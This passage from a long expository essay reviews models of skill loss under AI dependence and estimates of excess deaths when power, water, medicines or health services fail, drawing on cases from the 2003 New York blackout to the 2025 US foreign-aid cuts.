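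In Lambiotte's model, a company that sold AI cheaply for four months could keep its customers after raising the price. Lambiotte let people occasionally switch at random, raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a lower price would, and later put it back. None of the simulated populations stayed dependent on AI after 15 weeks at the higher value, but all of them did after 17 weeks.

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the weeks and thresholds are only illustrations. Some of the model's assumptions may also make going back look harder than it is. In the model, skill falls to zero if people use AI for long enough, whereas the 747 pilots could still handle the controls after years of automation. People in the model also relearn no faster than they first learned and never plan ahead, although an employer who foresaw the problem could require weekly practice. Lambiotte also considers that AI work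 may lose value as more people use the same tools and produce similar results, which would make going back easier. If its value falls by *c* when everyone uses it, the threshold for going back rises by *c*.

In Krakauer's model, a single person can fall into a similar trap. Someone with less skill relies more on the tool and therefore practises less. In his simulations, a person who had never learned the skill became dependent once the tool's availability passed about 38% of its maximum, while a well-trained person became dependent only at about 87%. Making the tool scarcer again restored the skill only after availability fell far below the level at which dependence had begun. These percentages also depend on values he chose, but they support teaching a skill before handing over the tool.

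If AI suddenly disappeared in Lambiotte's model, everyone would start practising at once, with no option of giving up. For skills that take five weeks to adjust, they would regain 90% of full skill in less than three months. Recovery is this quick because people in the model can relearn by practising without teachers. The Polar Inuit had plenty of reason to practise building kayaks, but they could not build them until visitors showed them how.

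## Deaths when electricity, water and sanitation fail

Someone who breathes with an electric ventilator can survive a blackout only as long as its battery lasts. When a power grid or a waterworks fails, death records give a rough measure of how much people depended on it. The measure is rough because most people who die in a blackout die of heart attacks and other illnesses that also kill people when the power is working.

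### Counting the extra deaths

Doctors seldom write "power cut" on a death certificate, so researchers estimate excess mortality, which is the actual number of deaths minus the number expected in that place and period without the event. They predict the expected number using a statistical model fitted to deaths in earlier years, allowing for the season, the day of the week, long-term trends and usually the temperature.

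Daily deaths vary by chance even when nothing unusual happens. Spain has about 1,160 deaths on an ordinary day in late April. If people die independently of one another, the total should fall within about 67 of that figure (roughly twice the square root of 1,160) on 95% of days. A blackout that killed 40 people in one day could easily go unnoticed in the total. Counting deaths over a week includes people who die later, but it also increases the chance variation to about 177 either way. Errors in the model used to estimate expected deaths widen the range further.

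A blackout may kill some very frail people who would have died within days anyway. Deaths in this group first rise and then drop below normal, so the group's excess deaths over a month may be close to zero. Epidemiologists call this mortality displacement.

Heat, storms and wars cause power cuts and also kill people directly, so researchers have to separate those deaths from the ones caused by the power cut. This is easiest for heat, because they can estimate how many people would have died on an equally hot day with the power on. People who died of overheating because a blackout stopped their air conditioning should be counted among the blackout's victims. Hurricanes and bombing campaigns are harder, because nobody can observe the same hurricane or campaign without the power cut.

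### New York, August 2003

New York lost power at about 4:10 pm on 14 August 2003, when the temperature was above 90 °F (32 °C), according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early morning, but not to the whole city until the following evening. The department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Cyprus Mail's *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 New York blackout*.

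The true number of deaths was probably much higher. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell modelled the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many more people died than expected during the two days of the blackout. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%), and other deaths, mainly from disease, rose by 25% (12% to 41%). In total, there were about 90 excess deaths.

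Although accidental deaths rose by the larger percentage, they made up only 12 of the 90 extra deaths. Another 38 were from heart and circulatory conditions, three from respiratory conditions and 37 from other health problems. If 12 extra accidental deaths were an increase of 122%, only about ten people would normally have died in accidents over those two days. That small baseline explains both the large percentage and the very wide interval.

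Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout did not only kill people who would have died within days anyway. It may have gone on killing people after the power came back, in which case the estimate of 90 extra deaths is too low. Or something else may have raised deaths that month, in which case the blackout caused fewer than 90. A single event can't settle which explanation is right, but chance is unlikely to explain most of an increase of 90 over roughly 320 expected deaths.

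### Ten hours in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm, for about ten hours in most places. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system to estimate excess deaths over three days, starting with the day of the blackout. They estimated 147, with an interval from −35 to 330, which includes zero and is therefore compatible with no effect. Among 162 three-day periods from the same weeks of six different years, eleven had a larger excess.

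Deaths were 20 below the expected number on the day itself, 84 above it the next day and 83 above it the day after. Chance alone would not often produce either increase. The three-day interval is as wide as the three daily intervals added together, which would be right only if the model erred in the same direction every day. If its errors were independent, the interval would run from about 42 to 252 extra deaths and exclude zero. The correct width is probably between the two, because errors on consecutive days tend to be related.

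The rise was clearest among people aged 65 to 84, who had 94 excess deaths, with an interval of 63 to 125. This interval is too narrow, because with 1,359 expected deaths, the number would vary by about 72 either way through chance alone. The excess of 94 is still larger than that variation.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval of 28 to 300, and six in Portugal, with an interval of −65 to 73. They built three models and tested each by predicting deaths one week ahead, using only earlier data, for every week of 2025 up to the blackout. They then used the best model to predict deaths in the week of the blackout.

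The two Spanish estimates are close, but they cover the same deaths, so the second is a check on the first team's method rather than new evidence. They differ on who died. Konstantinoudis and Riou found the largest rise among people aged 85 and over, mostly women, and no clear rise at ages 65 to 84. The intervals overlap, so it is safer to say only that most of the extra deaths were among older people.

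In Portugal, 28 fewer people aged 85 and over died on the day of the blackout than expected, and the interval excluded zero. This result is a reason for caution, because the blackout presumably did not prevent deaths. With so many combinations of age, sex, country and period, a few will look unusual by chance. Relatives or officials may also have found or recorded some of that day's deaths only later, which would also help explain why deaths in Spain rose the next day.

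Over the full week, the estimated excess deaths in Spain fell to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. Some of the people who died might have died within days anyway, or including the calmer days at the end of the week may have hidden a real effect.

New York had about 11 excess deaths per million residents and Spain between three and four. New York was hotter, its blackout lasted longer and many more of its residents presumably lived in tall buildings. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* found more hospital admissions among older Americans in 2018 after longer power cuts, but found no length below which a cut was harmless.

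### Months without power in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria reached Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its electricity grid. In early 2018, Nishant Kishore and colleagues visited about 3,300 randomly chosen households and found that, by the end of 2017, the households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 days without running water.

The government's first count was 64 deaths. Kishore's team surveyed households about deaths and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of the year. The interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the sample included only a few dozen deaths after the hurricane. A government-commissioned study put the toll at 2,975. According to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, a later review of all the estimates concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 people may have died between September and early spring.

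The official figure was so low because it included only deaths that someone had linked to the hurricane in writing. Puerto Rico had not yet adopted the American procedure for certifying deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* adds that doctors often did not know how to fill in death certificates after a disaster, and that offices relied on paper records. If a woman with lung disease died after her oxygen machine stopped, her doctor could truthfully give lung disease as the cause without mentioning the power cut.

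Researchers who use death records don't need anyone to make that connection, but they do need to know how many people were still on the island. Suppose a population normally has 1,000 deaths a month and 5% of its people leave. If those who left had the same death rate as those who stayed, the expected number falls to 950. A month with 1,050 deaths then has an excess of 100 rather than 50. Many Puerto Ricans left after Maria, so estimates that ignored the migration were too low. The studies also covered different periods, and Kishore's was the shortest.

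None of these figures measures deaths from the loss of electricity alone. Maria also drowned people, destroyed homes and blocked roads, and many patients could not get treatment or medicines. Comparing people who went through the same storm with and without electricity better isolates the effect of a power cut. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* did this for residents of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma. Residents of homes that lost power had 24% higher odds of dying within a week, with an interval of 5% to 47%, and 12% higher odds within 30 days. Those homes may also have suffered more wind damage and flooding, which could explain some of the difference. Nursing home residents are also much frailer than most people, so their risk can't be applied to a whole island.

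### Filters and typhoid in American cities

Records of water treatment mostly describe cities gaining a system rather than losing one. Around 1900, waterborne diseases caused almost a quarter of reported deaths from infection in major American cities, according to *Water and Filth*. Typhoid was one of the worst. Its bacteria leave the body in faeces, and many cities drew their drinking water from rivers that received sewage from towns upstream. Sand filters trap most of the bacteria, and chlorine kills many of those that remain.

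Albany, in New York State, took its water from the Hudson, downstream of the sewers of Troy and other towns. *Water Filtration in America* (1901) reports that typhoid had killed an average of 85 people a year there over nine years. The city began to filter its water in August 1899, and in the next eleven months 24 people died of typhoid, a rate about 70% lower. Those months included late summer and early autumn, when typhoid usually peaked, so the season does not explain the fall. The report gives no figures for similar cities without filters, so part of the drop could have had other causes.

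Later research confirms that clean water greatly reduced typhoid. *Changes in historical typhoid transmission across 16 U.S. cities, 1889-1931* links falling transmission to overall spending on water and sewer systems. The effect of clean water on total mortality is much less certain. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller attributed nearly half of the decline in total mortality in major American cities in the early twentieth century to filtration and chlorination. *Racial Inequality in the Prime of Life* explains that other economists later added more cities, corrected transcription errors and changed some measurements. They found nearly the same effect of filtration on typhoid, but a smaller effect on total mortality that they could not distinguish from zero.

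Filters may still have prevented deaths from other diseases. If typhoid caused 3% of a city's deaths, ending it would lower total mortality by only 3%, and a bad winter of influenza could hide that. But Cutler and Miller's estimate could be right only if clean water also prevented many deaths that doctors did not record as typhoid, particularly among infants. The evidence for that is mixed. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* reports that some studies found little or no reduction in infant deaths and deaths from diarrhoea. Infants could also catch diarrhoeal infections from milk, food and unwashed hands, which a filter at the waterworks would not prevent.

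If a modern city stopped treating its water, its death rates might be lower than those of 1899, because residents could boil water or buy it in bottles, and antibiotics cure typhoid. But a large city may have no other source of water, and its sewers may need electric pumps, which could push death rates up.

### Iraq after the bombing of its power stations

Iraq's water and sewage systems depended heavily on electricity. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after it invaded Kuwait, and an American-led alliance bombed Iraq's power stations in January and February 1991. The International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) describes what happened next, based on the work of 87 researchers who visited in August and September 1991.

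Baghdad and the cities to its south are flat, so their sewers need pumps to lift the sewage towards the treatment works. When the power failed, the pumps stopped and sewage backed up into streets and houses. Baghdad's 252 pumping stations suffered 1,600 blockages. Treatment works without power discharged raw sewage into rivers that people downstream used for water. Drinking water mains also lost pressure, which can let sewage seep in from broken pipes nearby. Chlorine would have killed some of the bacteria, but every plant the engineers visited was rationing it. Of 158 household water samples, 106 were grossly contaminated with bacteria that can indicate sewage.

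Bombs had damaged few of the waterworks themselves. The engineers blamed an unreliable electricity supply and shortages of chlorine and spare parts, so both the bombing and the sanctions contributed. Armed uprisings after the war led to looting, and many Kurds fled into the mountains. The team's health researchers said it was nearly impossible to separate the effects of war, sanctions and unrest.

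The number of children who died is even harder to establish. The best-known surveys gave these rates:

| Survey | Deaths under age five per 1,000 births, before | Deaths under age five per 1,000 births, after |
|---|---|---|
| International team, 1991 | 43 (1985–90) | 128 (January–August 1991) |
| UN food agency, Baghdad, 1995 | 33 | 245 |
| Unicef, centre and south, 1999 | 59 (1990) | 116 (1991), 142 (1998) |
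| Three national surveys, 2004–2011 | Slightly below the 1991 rate | About 40 (1995–2000) |

*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) rejects the high figures. Iraq's government supplied the field staff for the 1995 survey, which led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths from sanctions. When interviewers went back to the same mothers, they could not confirm many of the deaths and found that some had been miscarriages or stillbirths. The government also supplied the staff in the centre and south for the much larger 1999 Unicef survey. The three later surveys, which Saddam Hussein's officials could not influence, show no huge and lasting rise in child mortality. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that his government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted.

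The evidence for deliberate falsification is indirect, since nobody has shown exactly who altered what. But three later surveys agree with each other and contradict the earlier one, and the United Nations quietly changed its estimates in 2009. Mothers may forget or avoid mentioning children who died long ago, so the later surveys could understate deaths in the early 1990s. Dyson and Cetorelli allow for this, and such omissions are unlikely to have hidden a rate three times as high.

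The 1991 survey, by contrast, used Jordanian interviewers who worked independently of the government. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992) used this survey to estimate that child mortality had more than tripled and that over 46,900 extra children had died in eight months. Dyson and Cetorelli think the survey probably understated deaths before 1991 and overstated them afterwards. Many dates of death were missing, and mothers may have left out earlier deaths.

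Baghdad is the best place to look for the effect of failed infrastructure, because it had no uprising. The team first reported that child mortality there had more than tripled, but the comparison rested on about eight deaths in the first eight months of 1990 and 28 in the same months of 1991. In the 1992 analysis, which compared 1991 with all the years since 1985, the increase was 70%. In the north, where families had fled into the mountains, it was fivefold. Failed pumps and treatment works very probably killed children in Iraq, but the surveys don't show how many.

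### What people could have done for themselves

Carbon monoxide is the clearest case in which knowledge alone could save lives. People die when they run generators or burn fuel indoors during a power cut, because the gas has no smell to warn them. Someone who knows the danger can put the generator outside at no cost. These deaths, like those in fires started by candles, come from attempts to replace the grid. Poisoning and fires together caused four of the eight deaths that officials reported in Spain and Portugal. But in New York, even if everyone had known how to avoid every accident, their knowledge would have prevented only about 12 of the 90 excess deaths.

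People who rely on electric medical equipment need more than knowledge. Portable oxygen machines run for two to eight hours on a battery, so many would have stopped before power returned to Spain. Their users needed a spare battery, an oxygen cylinder or transport to a hospital with a generator. Planning seems to be common among such people. In a survey by the NYC Health Department, 70% of respondents whose household included someone using electric medical equipment had a flashlight and three days of food and water, compared with 56% of others. The study of older Americans found lower admission rates in counties where many people used medical equipment at home, although power cuts had been expected to do the most harm there. Equipment users may have been better prepared, but county averages can't show what individuals did.

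Most of New York's extra deaths were from heart disease and other illnesses, and knowledge could probably have prevented only some of them. Buildings of more than six floors relied on electric pumps for water, as *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* explains, and the lifts had stopped too. An elderly man on the fifteenth floor might have known to drink plenty and avoid exertion in the heat, but he would have had to climb the stairs if he went out for water, unless a neighbour carried it up for him. If he had a heart attack, someone trained in resuscitation might keep him alive for a while, but he would still need an ambulance and a hospital. Emergency incidents in the city roughly doubled during the blackout, although the median response took only a minute longer.

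In Iraq, mothers often knew what to do about dirty water. Women in the south told the International Study Team that they collected rainwater and let the dirt settle before drinking it. One said, "We boil water only for infants." Boiling enough for the whole family would have taken too much fuel, and boiling made the salty river water taste worse. Knowledge could still have helped once a child had diarrhoea, because a parent can often prevent fatal dehydration by giving the child sugar and salt mixed with water in the right proportions, but that water also has to be safe.

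The 1992 analysis found that allowing for mothers' education made no material difference to the rise in child deaths. The rise was therefore not due to a difference in mothers' education before and after the war began, but education may still have protected some children. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare the rise among the children of educated mothers with the rise among other children.

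Skilled repair crews restored much of Iraq's electricity. At the Mulla Abdullah power station, they had 11 of 12 generators running again by late August, partly by using pieces from other damaged stations. But by then engineers across the country had used up most of the parts they could salvage. European, Japanese and North American companies had built the stations, and Iraq could not manufacture replacement parts.

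## Deaths when medicines and health services stop

Iraq's engineers knew how to repair their power stations but ran out of parts. Similarly, when medicines stop arriving, patients may die of diseases that doctors have long known how to treat.

### Type 1 diabetes

Insulin lets the body's cells take sugar from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none. Without injections, they burn fat instead of sugar, which makes their blood acidic, and they become dehydrated, fall into a coma and die. *Diabetes and natural and man-made disasters*, a 2025 review, lists insulin among the few drugs whose sudden loss can kill within days.

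Before doctors had insulin, new patients usually lived longer than that, because the pancreas still makes a little at first. People who developed diabetes before the age of 30 died an average of 1.4 years later, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Relative Risk of Mortality for Type 1 Diabetes*. *Frederick G Banting (1891-1941)* reports that the death rate at the Joslin Clinic in Boston was 824 per 1,000 between 1897 and 1914 and 386 per 1,000 between 1914 and 1922. If these are yearly rates, they imply that average survival rose from about 1.2 years to 2.6. The improvement probably came from near-starvation diets, which doctors adopted around 1914. Better knowledge without the drug therefore gave patients perhaps another year and a half of life.

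In January 1922, Leonard Thompson, a Canadian boy who had survived type 1 diabetes for two and a half years, became the first patient to receive insulin. He lived another thirteen years. A ten-year-old diagnosed with the disease in 2021 could expect to live 65 more years in a high-income country but only 13 in a low-income one, according to model estimates in *Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. Poverty and other diseases explain some of the gap, but most ten-year-olds in low-income countries can expect to live several more decades.

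The same model estimates that about 35,000 people with diabetes died undiagnosed in 2021, within a year of their first symptoms. Vomiting and rapid breathing are easy to mistake for malaria or pneumonia. Even if a clinic had insulin, it could not treat these patients until somebody suspected diabetes and tested their blood or urine.

### When war cuts off insulin

Diabetics in Jersey died after insulin ran out during the German occupation in the Second World War. Eva Saxl, a diabetic in Shanghai, survived only because she and her husband made their own insulin. There are few counts of such deaths in recent wars, partly because the clinics that would have recorded them were closed or cut off.

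The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, began in November 2020. *War and Health Care Services Utilization for Chronic Diseases* found that the health facilities it studied were treating 174 people with type 1 diabetes just before the war. From January 2021 they treated between 10 and 34 a month. At one hospital, in Hawzien, the number of patients being treated for five chronic diseases fell from 1,428 to 13, and none of its 398 HIV patients still came. The study did not trace the patients who stopped coming. Some of those with type 1 diabetes may have fled or found insulin elsewhere, but any who went without it for long would almost certainly have died.

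Surveys of patients can easily miss such deaths because only survivors can answer. In *Awareness of diabetes and diabetic retinopathy among a group of diabetic patients*, a survey in Damascus, 107 of 260 patients had stopped their medication for at least a month during the previous seven years, and 80 of those 107 said the drugs were unavailable. Most of the 107 presumably had type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin, because few people with type 1 could survive such a gap.

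Doctors in these places knew what their patients needed. But *Assessing health systems for type 1 diabetes in sub-Saharan Africa* explains that besides insulin, a patient needs syringes, a way to monitor the disease, trained staff and a distribution system that reaches the whole country. If any of these fails, insulin in a central warehouse is of little use. An earlier survey of 25 African countries found that large city hospitals in half of them often lacked insulin, and that only five countries had a regular supply in rural areas. Few doctors could make insulin as the Saxls did, and one who spent months trying would have little time for other patients.

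### Ebola and the diseases it displaced

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people and interrupted treatment for other diseases. Health workers died, and many clinics closed because the remaining staff could not cope. Patients stayed away for fear of infection, and attendance at some outpatient clinics fell to 10% of normal. Curfews, closed borders and disrupted transport stopped others from collecting their medicines.

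Parpia, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from Malaria, HIV/AIDS*, estimated how many people died as a result in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Nobody had counted these deaths, so the team simulated them:

1. They built a model for each disease, using published figures for how many people had it, how many received treatment, and how likely patients were to die with and without treatment.
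2. They ran the models with many combinations of plausible values and kept those that gave a realistic number of deaths before the epidemic.
3. They cut treatment by half between June 2014 and March 2015 and calculated how many more people would die.

| Estimated extra deaths if treatment fell by half | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, children under five | 4,275 | 788 | 1,755 |
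| HIV, ages 15–49 | 713 | 155 | 223 |
| Tuberculosis, all ages | 1,281 | 592 | 841 |
| Total | 6,269 | 1,535 | 2,819 |
| Reported Ebola deaths, to early March 2015 | 2,170 | 4,162 | 3,629 |

The extra deaths add up to about 10,600, slightly more than the 9,961 that officials had attributed to Ebola by then. But the total depends heavily on the assumption that treatment fell by half. With a 10% fall the models give about 3,100 extra deaths, and with a 90% fall about 20,200. Even if treatment did fall by half, the estimates are uncertain. Guinea's total, for example, could be between about 2,600 and 12,400.

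Clinic records suggest that the fall in health-care use varied widely. *Effects of the West Africa Ebola Virus Disease on Health-Care Utilization*, a review of earlier studies, reports that health facilities in Guinea saw 15% fewer cases of fever, while one hospital in Sierra Leone admitted 80% fewer children with malaria. At HIV clinics in Guinea, 47% fewer new patients started treatment. *The Ebola-effect in Guinea 2014-15* compared similar malaria seasons in Guéckédou, the district at the centre of the outbreak, and in Koubia, which had no Ebola. Visits for young children in Guéckédou fell by 20%, from 4,616 to 3,700, then partly recovered. Visits in Koubia were steadier, so Ebola probably caused most of the drop.

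A 50% fall in treatment may therefore be too high a figure for Guinea. But Parpia and colleagues found that any fall of more than 15% there would have caused more deaths from the three diseases than Ebola did. In Sierra Leone, treatment would have had to fall by more than 65% to have the same effect.

The number of deaths also depended on how quickly each disease kills. Severe malaria can kill up to 80% of untreated patients, often within days, while untreated HIV takes years to kill. Halving HIV treatment for nine months therefore raised HIV deaths by only 9 to 16% in the model, compared with about 50% for malaria. Parpia's team assumed that treatment for mild malaria continued as before, since parents usually buy the drugs from a shop. A child with severe malaria needs injections and often a blood transfusion, which parents could not provide themselves. *Malaria morbidity and mortality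 in Ebola-affected countries caused by decreased health-care capacity* (Walker, White and colleagues, 2015) modelled a complete halt to malaria care, so its results are better read as a worst case than as an estimate of what happened.

### Diphtheria and measles return

Vaccination can lapse for years before anyone falls ill, so the harm is easy to miss. Diphtheria is a throat infection whose bacteria release a toxin that can block the airway and damage the heart. The Soviet Union began vaccinating all children against it in the late 1950s and kept it under control for more than two decades, but it came back in the 1990s. *Diphtheria in the former Soviet Union* (1998) reports more than 140,000 cases and 4,000 deaths. Cases reached 50,425 in 1995, then fell by 60% in a year as governments vaccinated adults as well as children.

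Most of the patients were adults. Many had been vaccinated in childhood but had lost their protection because they had not had boosters or been exposed to the bacteria. Soviet doctors had also exempted many children from vaccination because of minor ailments, and some parents distrusted the vaccine. These causes of the epidemic predated the collapse of the Soviet Union, but the collapse made the epidemic harder to stop because people moved around and some of the new states ran short of supplies.

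Russia had about three-quarters of the cases but only two-thirds of the deaths. Roughly 2.5% of Russian patients died, compared with 3.8% in the other republics. Shortages of antitoxin, which neutralises the toxin if doctors give it early, could explain the difference, as could unreported mild cases outside Russia.

Samoa suspended measles vaccination in 2018 even though it had the vaccine and the staff to give it. In July of that year, two infants had died after nurses mixed the vaccine with an expired muscle relaxant instead of water. The suspension lasted months, many parents lost confidence in the vaccine, and the share of infants vaccinated fell to about a third. Measles arrived the following year, infecting about 5,700 people, nearly 3% of the population, and killing 83, mostly small children. The government did not organise a mass campaign until the outbreak was under way, when it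 closed its offices for two days and sent vaccinators from house to house. Almost everyone was soon vaccinated.

### Russia after the Soviet collapse

Diphtheria accounts for very little of the general rise in deaths in the former Soviet Union. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 65 years in 1987 to under 58 in 1994, and for women from about 74 to 71. Russia recorded some 640,000 more deaths in 1994 than in 1990, partly because its population was ageing, while diphtheria killed about 2,700 Russians in the whole epidemic. Deaths from tuberculosis, which also reflect failing health care, more than doubled over the decade but made up a small part of the total.

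Death rates rose fastest among working-age men. If failing health care had been the main cause, infants and old people should have suffered most. David Leon and colleagues reported in 1997 that deaths from alcohol, accidents and violence had climbed steeply, while deaths from cancer had hardly changed. The stable cancer figures suggest that the rise was real, because a mistake in counting the population or registering deaths would have affected them too.

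Alcohol also explains the timing better. Mikhail Gorbachev restricted the sale of alcohol in 1985, and men's life expectancy rose by about three years almost at once, then fell again when the campaign faded. Some of the people who died in the early 1990s were therefore heavy drinkers whom the campaign had kept alive for a few more years, and they might have died then even if the Soviet Union had survived. David Zaridze and colleagues later asked the families of about 49,000 dead people in three Siberian cities how much the dead had drunk, and attributed more than half of deaths between the ages of 15 and 54 to alcohol. Relatives may misremember, but only very large errors could explain away an effect of that size.

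The effects of the economic shock are harder to separate from those of drinking, because people who lost their jobs or savings may have drunk more, and vodka became cheap compared with food. In 2009 David Stuckler and colleagues linked rapid privatisation to a rise of about 13% in death rates among working-age men across the former communist countries. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach re-examined the question and found that the evidence did not support this link. Poland and the Czech Republic also went through abrupt economic change, yet their death rates soon began to fall, so economic shock by itself cannot explain the deaths.

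The evidence best supports alcohol as the main cause of the rise in deaths. But heart disease accounted for much of the rise, and both binge drinking and untreated high blood pressure can lead to a fatal heart attack. A death certificate that lists only heart disease can't show whether drinking or an interrupted supply of medicine led to the death.

### Cuba's hungry years

At about the same time, Cuba lost the Soviet trade and subsidies it depended on. Food, fuel and imported medicines became scarce. By one estimate, the average Cuban's daily intake fell from about 2,900 calories to 1,900. Buses stopped for lack of fuel, so people walked or rode bicycles that the government had imported. Adults lost about five kilograms on average.

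Manuel Franco and colleagues reported in 2007 that deaths from diabetes fell by 51%, from coronary heart disease by 35% and from all causes by 18% between 1997 and 2002, several years after the worst shortages. A delay is plausible because arteries take time to recover, but the economy was improving by then, and medical supplies with it, which may also have contributed. Diabetes deaths began to rise again after people regained the weight, which makes weight loss a more convincing explanation.

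The shortages also did serious harm. In 1992 and 1993, more than 50,000 Cubans developed a nerve disease that blurred their sight or numbed their legs. Researchers linked it mainly to a lack of B vitamins, made worse by smoking. The government gave vitamins to the whole population, and the epidemic subsided. Richard Garfield and Sarah Santana found that death rates among people over 65 rose by about 15% between 1989 and 1993, while infant mortality continued to fall.

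Cuba lacked food, fuel and drugs, but it kept its doctors, its clinics and a rationing system that gave priority to children and pregnant women. That probably explains why infants did better than old people. Cubans also drank and smoked less as both became harder to afford, whereas Russians could still get cheap vodka. Some goods that a modern economy supplies shorten lives, and losing them can partly offset the loss of medicines, though not for someone with type 1 diabetes who has no insulin.

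### The American aid cuts

On 20 January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid, and four days later it ordered aid programmes to stop work. It later exempted some life-saving services, but cancelled many contracts and dissolved USAID, its main aid agency. The US HIV programme, PEPFAR, had been supporting treatment for about 20.6 million people. HIV drugs stop the virus from multiplying but do not remove it, so patients have to take them for life.

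Researchers soon projected how many people would die. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* estimated that permanently ending all American HIV funding would cause 4.1 million more AIDS deaths by 2030, with a range of 1.6 to 6.6 million. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* projected more than 14 million extra deaths from all causes by 2030. A later study, described in CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, included cuts by other countries. Each projection depends on a particular set of cuts. The first was based on a complete end to American HIV funding, but the United States kept paying for much HIV treatment.

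Other researchers have estimated deaths that had already occurred. Kenny and Sandefur's *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* estimates between 500,000 and a million, based on how far spending had fallen by the end of the 2025 financial year. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* reports a running total of more than 787,000 from Brooke Nichols of Boston University. In the same article, Davide Rasella, who led the projection of 14 million deaths, is reassured that independent groups reached similar answers. But all of them inferred deaths from lost funding or services, so their estimates would all be too high if they overestimated how much care would disappear.

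Clinic records allow a partial check. In *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (2026), Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues analysed PEPFAR data from 31,628 sites. Many sites temporarily stopped reporting, which can look like a collapse in treatment, so the team separately analysed those that reported every quarter.

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Clinics that reported every quarter | All sites |
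|---|---|---|
| People on treatment (July–September) | +0.3% | −1.3% |
| People starting treatment | −16% | −24% |
| HIV tests | −6% | −18% |
| New HIV diagnoses | −13% | −25% |
| Infants tested for HIV | −6% | −20% |
| People starting preventive drugs | −27% | −33% |

At the clinics that reported throughout, the number of people on treatment dropped by 2.3% in the first three months of 2025 and had recovered by the autumn. Governments had moved staff and money to keep treatment going. Patients also had pills at home. Just before the freeze, half had collected a six-month supply at their latest visit, and another 36% had enough for three to five months. These figures may still be too optimistic, because 3.9% of sites, which had been treating about 442,000 people, stopped reporting, and the data don't show what happened to those patients.

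UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026) estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025, down from 600,000 in 2024. Deaths had been falling by about 30,000 a year since 2020, so the 2025 estimate shows no effect from US funding cuts. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* cites modelling that attributed more than 120,000 deaths to PEPFAR disruptions by November 2025. Both estimates can be right only if deaths would have fallen by about 150,000 that year without the cuts, five times the usual drop.

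That makes the 120,000 figure look too high but doesn't refute it. UNAIDS calculates AIDS deaths with a model too, and its range for 2025, 440,000 to 740,000, is wide enough to hide an effect of that size. Few of the worst-affected countries register every death. The cuts also eliminated the jobs of many of the workers who collected mortality data, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026), an Associated Press report.

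Reporters have found individual deaths that followed the American aid cuts. Daniel, Augustine and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts*, describe three children whose parents said that the loss of American-funded services played a part. *Marco Rubio said no one has died due to U.S. aid cuts*, from The Public's Radio, describes other cases, including a five-year-old in South Sudan who could not get his HIV drugs and a woman in Myanmar who could not get oxygen. American officials have insisted that nobody died because of the cuts. It is hard to prove that treatment would have saved a particular person, but deaths after people lose access to oxygen or HIV drugs are strong evidence against that claim. Such cases can't show whether the total is in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands.

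Patients lacked different things in different places. The woman in Myanmar needed oxygen. In Nepal, the Associated Press found that more pregnant women and babies had died after poor, uneducated women lost programmes that provided nutrition and prenatal care. Doctors there still knew how to manage a dangerous pregnancy, but they could not treat a woman who didn't know she was in danger and had not been sent to them.

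HIV clinics mostly kept their drug supplies but lost staff. The number of PEPFAR-supported health workers who dealt directly with patients fell by 24%, and the losses were among community workers, who find people at risk and encourage them to be tested. People who don't know they are infected can't be treated, even where drugs are available. Diagnoses fell, though some of the fall may reflect fewer infections. Honermann and colleagues expect the effects on deaths to appear later, because someone who misses a test in 2025 may not become seriously ill for years.

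## How much of survival rests on shared tools

How much survival depends on shared tools varies with which tools disappear, for how long, and whether people can rebuild them. An HIV patient with six months of pills at home could get through the first weeks of the American aid freeze, but would eventually die if the supply never came back. A city that has lost its power station but still has engineers, manuals and a steelworks is much better off than one that has lost those too.

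The answer also depends on what we count. Researchers can estimate the extra deaths after a ten-hour blackout. But if farming had never existed, most people now alive would not have been born, and a count of deaths would miss them. For a loss on that scale, researchers compare life expectancies or estimate how many people the land could feed.

### How long foragers live

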